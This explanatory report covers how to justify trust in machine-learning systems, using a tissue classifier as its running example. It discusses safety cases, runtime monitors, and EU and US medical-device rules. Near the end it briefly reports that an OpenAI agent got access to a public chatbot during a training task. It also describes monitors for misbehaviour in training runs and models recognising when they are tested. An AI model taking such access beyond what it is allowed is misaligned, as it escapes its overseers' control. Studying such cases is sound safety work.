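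This kind of knowledge could help the laboratory decide which record is relevant. Suppose an engineer discovers that the classifier labels a patch "tumour" whenever its average colour is darker than a certain level. If she also knows that healthy tissue looks darker than that on a new scanner, she can predict that the classifier will mislabel it, without testing any patches. She needs both facts, because from the colour rule alone she can predict the label but not whether it will be correct.

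Durán describes another case, in which a network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction fitted the data, but it reflected differences in patients' care. Doctors could easily misread it as applying to patients who receive equal care. Durán uses the case to show that technical and scientific indicators aren't enough without debate among users. The case also supports transparency, because a doctor who can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk has a reason to ask why.

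Duede doubts that existing methods provide enough knowledge of this kind. He points out that most of them explain a model's response to particular inputs, while scientists need general rules that show where the model will fail. Some of the explanations are also fragile.

Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, aims to improve on a record of reliability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews the field. Earlier work includes studies of how small networks add whole numbers. If such a study found that a network can carry a 1 to the next column but no further, a researcher could predict that it would fail on 999 + 1, even if no test had included such a sum.

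Large models are much harder to analyse. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights by using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. But sparse autoencoders are learned models too, and Barez and colleagues list several ways they can fail, such as finding different features when retrained from a different random starting point. Finding information in a network's activity also doesn't show that the network uses it.

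Barez and colleagues say that people still don't fully understand how neural networks will behave in unfamiliar situations. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly, and they warn that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. A laboratory should therefore treat an explanation of a large network as a hypothesis, use it to predict what the network will do with unusual inputs, and test those predictions. If the explanation correctly predicts failures that nobody would otherwise have expected, the laboratory has some reason to rely on it for untested inputs.

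### When other people bear the harm

Even if a belief is justified, it may be wrong to act on it. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people tend to adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so. They argue that some high-stakes uses also need a moral justification, which reliability doesn't provide. They propose surrounding a model's outputs with robust human processes, which they call a moral "wrapper". Buijsman notes that people who oversee AI systems often merely approve the outputs, so a human reviewer alone isn't enough.

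Suppose the laboratory's first scanner serves a large city hospital and the second a rural clinic. The laboratory could use the classifier for both and truthfully report 95% accuracy, even though the clinic would supply 10% of the patches and 64% of the errors. Publishing a separate figure for each scanner would show this disparity, but it wouldn't settle whether the clinic's patients should bear that risk so that the laboratory can work faster, or whether the laboratory needs their consent.

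Strange errors make it harder to decide who is responsible. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that developers and doctors can't be blamed for failing to foresee a particular strange error, because nobody yet has a theory for predicting such errors. Developers and doctors can still be blamed for errors that careful analysis would have revealed, or for ignoring the known possibility of strange ones. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may need to cover this possibility, and that institutions should look for ways to compensate injured patients without first finding someone at fault.

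## How do safety cases and regulations combine advance evidence with monitoring?

Before a hospital installs the tumour classifier, someone has to make a single decision based on the test scores, proofs and monitoring plans together. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI models should write them too.

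### From evidence to claims

A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each, with an argument linking the evidence to the claim. Lee and colleagues distinguish five kinds of inference in these arguments. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, software with no network access can't send patients' data over a network, but the premise becomes false if a technician connects a network cable. Among the others, inductive inferences extend test results to untested cases, statistical inferences add margins of error, and arguments by analogy rely on the good record of a similar system.

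Abductive inferences go from an observation to its most likely explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a program kept crashing, and engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating. They fixed a leak and the crashes stopped, so they concluded the leak had caused them. Lee and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

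Some of their other examples are weaker than they look. In one, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the permitted maximum is 0.25. If the score is a failure rate measured on 50 independent cases, Hoeffding's margin is 19 percentage points, so the true rate could be 37%. Reducing the margin to 7 points, the gap between the score and the maximum, would take about 380 cases. In another, a diagnostic tool counts as safe because hospitals have used a similar one safely for two years and only the interface has changed. But a new interface can change what doctors notice and how they act on it.

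Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. Many of the studies' claims were comparisons, such as "no worse than the existing system", that didn't establish how safe the existing system was. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

### A safety case for the tissue classifier

Suppose pathologists will examine only the patches that the classifier labels "tumour", plus a random 1% of all patches. The hospital decides that the classifier may miss at most 5% of the patches that contain tumour. Testing cannot set this limit, because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A tumour usually covers several patches, so missing one patch need not mean missing the cancer, but the classifier may well miss neighbouring patches together. A short safety case could contain the following claims.

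| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier never receives patches from unapproved scanners | A formal proof about the short program that reads the scanner's name in each image file | Proven, if the files name the right scanner |
| The classifier misses at most 5% of tumour patches in the archive | It missed 150 of 5,000 drawn at random | Estimated: 3%, give or take 1.9 points, with 95% confidence |
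| The test labels are correct | A second pathologist relabelled a sample | Estimated from that sample |
| The installed model is the one the laboratory tested | An automatic comparison of the two files | Checked at every start |
| New tumour patches are no harder than those in the archive | The scanner and the stain supplier are the same | Assumed, and watched through the random 1% |
| Staff stop using the classifier after an alarm | A written procedure | Assumed, and watched through regular drills |

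Comparing the files matters because, as Lee and colleagues note, suppliers can update a model without the owner's control. Evidence gathered before an update supports few conclusions about the new weights.

Writing the claims side by side also shows whether the monitor measures the right quantity. An alarm based on the overall error rate would be useless here, because a classifier that finds no tumour at all can still be 95% accurate. The laboratory has to count misses among tumour patches, which make up one in twenty patches in its random sample. The doubling bet needs about 145 tumour patches to detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10%, so pathologists would have to label about 2,900 patches. By then the classifier would have processed 290,000 patches and missed about 1,450 with tumour.

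### Keeping a learned component within limits

Runtime assurance makes safety depend less on the learned model. A simple monitor watches the model and switches to a fallback before the system can leave its safe range. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the learned model. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI rely on a similar switch to a fallback.

Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must never go lower than 50 metres above the ground. The fallback is a full-power climb. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the drone's height and speed and calculates whether the fallback could still stop the descent above 50 metres if the network made the drone dive as hard as possible until the next reading.

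Say the drone is descending at 8 metres per second. Before the next reading, the network can increase this to at most 8.5, and the drone sinks about 0.8 metres. The fallback reduces the rate of descent by at least 2 metres per second every second, so from 8.5 it needs at most

8.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 18.1 metres

to stop the descent. If the altimeter can overstate the height by a metre, the monitor has to switch when the reading is less than about 20 metres above the floor.

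The proof goes from one reading to the next. The monitor leaves the network in control only if there will still be enough room for the fallback at the next reading. If there is then too little room to leave the network in control for another tenth of a second, the fallback takes over at once. A drone that starts with enough room therefore never sinks below the floor, whatever the network does, even if an attacker has replaced it. The proof doesn't show that the drone will deliver anything, since a bad network could keep triggering the fallback.

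The guarantee still depends on physics and sensors. If a downdraught halves the fallback's braking, the drone needs about 36 metres to stop and could sink about 17 metres below the floor. The altimeter must stay within its stated error, the speed reading must not be lower than the true rate of descent, and the network must not be able to slow down or overwrite the monitor. Engineers have to establish all this by testing, but they can test an altimeter far more thoroughly than a network's response to every possible scene. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a system of this type in F-16 fighters, with a pilot instead of a network. The system takes over and pulls the aircraft up when a crash into the ground is imminent.

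The laboratory can fall back on a pathologist, who can examine any patch, but it has no simple program that can calculate when a label is about to be wrong. It can verify the check on the scanner's name. For anything subtler, it has to rely on learned detectors or wait for correct labels.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts duties on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The table compares the two sets of rules for a company that sells tumour-classifying software.

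| Stage | EU AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with the accuracy declared in the instructions | Evidence that the device is safe and effective or, for most AI devices, substantially equivalent to one already on sale |
| Planned changes | Article 43: a system that keeps learning needs no new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance | Section 515C: no new submission for changes that follow an authorised "predetermined change control plan" |
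| After release | Article 72: a documented system for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the product's lifetime | Mandatory reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions; draft guidance of January 2025 recommends plans for monitoring performance |

Neither law sets a general figure for accuracy. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. No test before release can establish this, so the provider needs the data collected under Article 72 to show that it still complies. The American test of substantial equivalence is partly an argument by analogy, with the weaknesses that Lee and colleagues describe. FDA guidance is not binding, and injury reports are a poor way to detect a slow rise in wrong labels because a missed tumour may not come to light for years.

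The European duties are not yet in force. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment also dropped the requirement that companies follow an official template for their monitoring plans.

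Legal 500 adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This fits learned models badly, because a hospital's switch to a new stain can halve a classifier's usefulness without any change to its design, and an old classifier would then remain outside Article 72. European medical device law would still require some surveillance of such a classifier after sale.

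The change control plans come closest to combining advance evidence with monitoring. Congress authorized them in Section 515C in December 2022, and FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for testing each one and the risks. The regulator approves this procedure before the future models exist. The company in the example might plan to retrain its classifier for new scanners and release an update only if a test shows, with 95% confidence, that the retrained classifier misses at most 5% of tumour patches.

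Such a procedure can still let through a bad model, because the risk of error grows with each test, as it does in monitoring. If the company tests 20 updates, each on fresh patches, and every update misses slightly more than 5%, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. A careful plan would allow for this growing risk.

### Safety cases for training

Companies that develop general-purpose models have started to apply the idea to training as well as release, because a model that can act on computers may do harm before its training is finished. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task.

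In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for mandatory "structured safety documentation" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

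According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation required by the guidelines must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new discovery that could undermine the argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

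This resembles runtime assurance, with the pause as the fallback. But the drone's monitor can calculate the condition that matters from height and speed, while OpenAI's monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. Nobody has proved that they catch all of these. The company also recommends tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, which is one cause of the evaluation gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

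In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. According to InfoCom, OpenAI then proposed that all companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds, but left open who would enforce this.

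### Confirmation bias and missing numbers

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases make such mistakes more likely, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She recommended that they look for ways it could be unsafe.

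Defenders reply that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge. *Safety Cases Explained*, a forum post, gives the example of a reviewer who points out that a safeguard fails under certain assumptions, so the company can revise its case. OpenAI's guidelines also require someone from another team to write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. These measures should help, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser for failing to do its job. OpenAI's dissenters and senior reviewers also work for the company that wants to finish the run.

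Another common complaint is that safety cases call a system "acceptably safe" without giving the probability that it is. That probability can fall quickly as the number of claims grows. If a case needs 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. If the claims may depend on one another in unknown ways, the 95% figures alone don't guarantee that this chance is above zero.

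Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate overall confidence in a safety case, but a 2017 review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed that these methods could give implausible results. Defenders of safety cases can therefore answer that an invented number would be worse than none, and that a hospital relying on a test score alone would make the same unquantified assumptions without writing them down.

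That answer is reasonable for the laboratory's claim that new tumour patches will be no harder than old ones, since nobody can defend a probability for it. But the laboratory can calculate what happens if the claim is false, as it did for a doubled miss rate. If the hospital finds 1,450 missed tumour patches unacceptable, it can have pathologists label a larger share of the patches.
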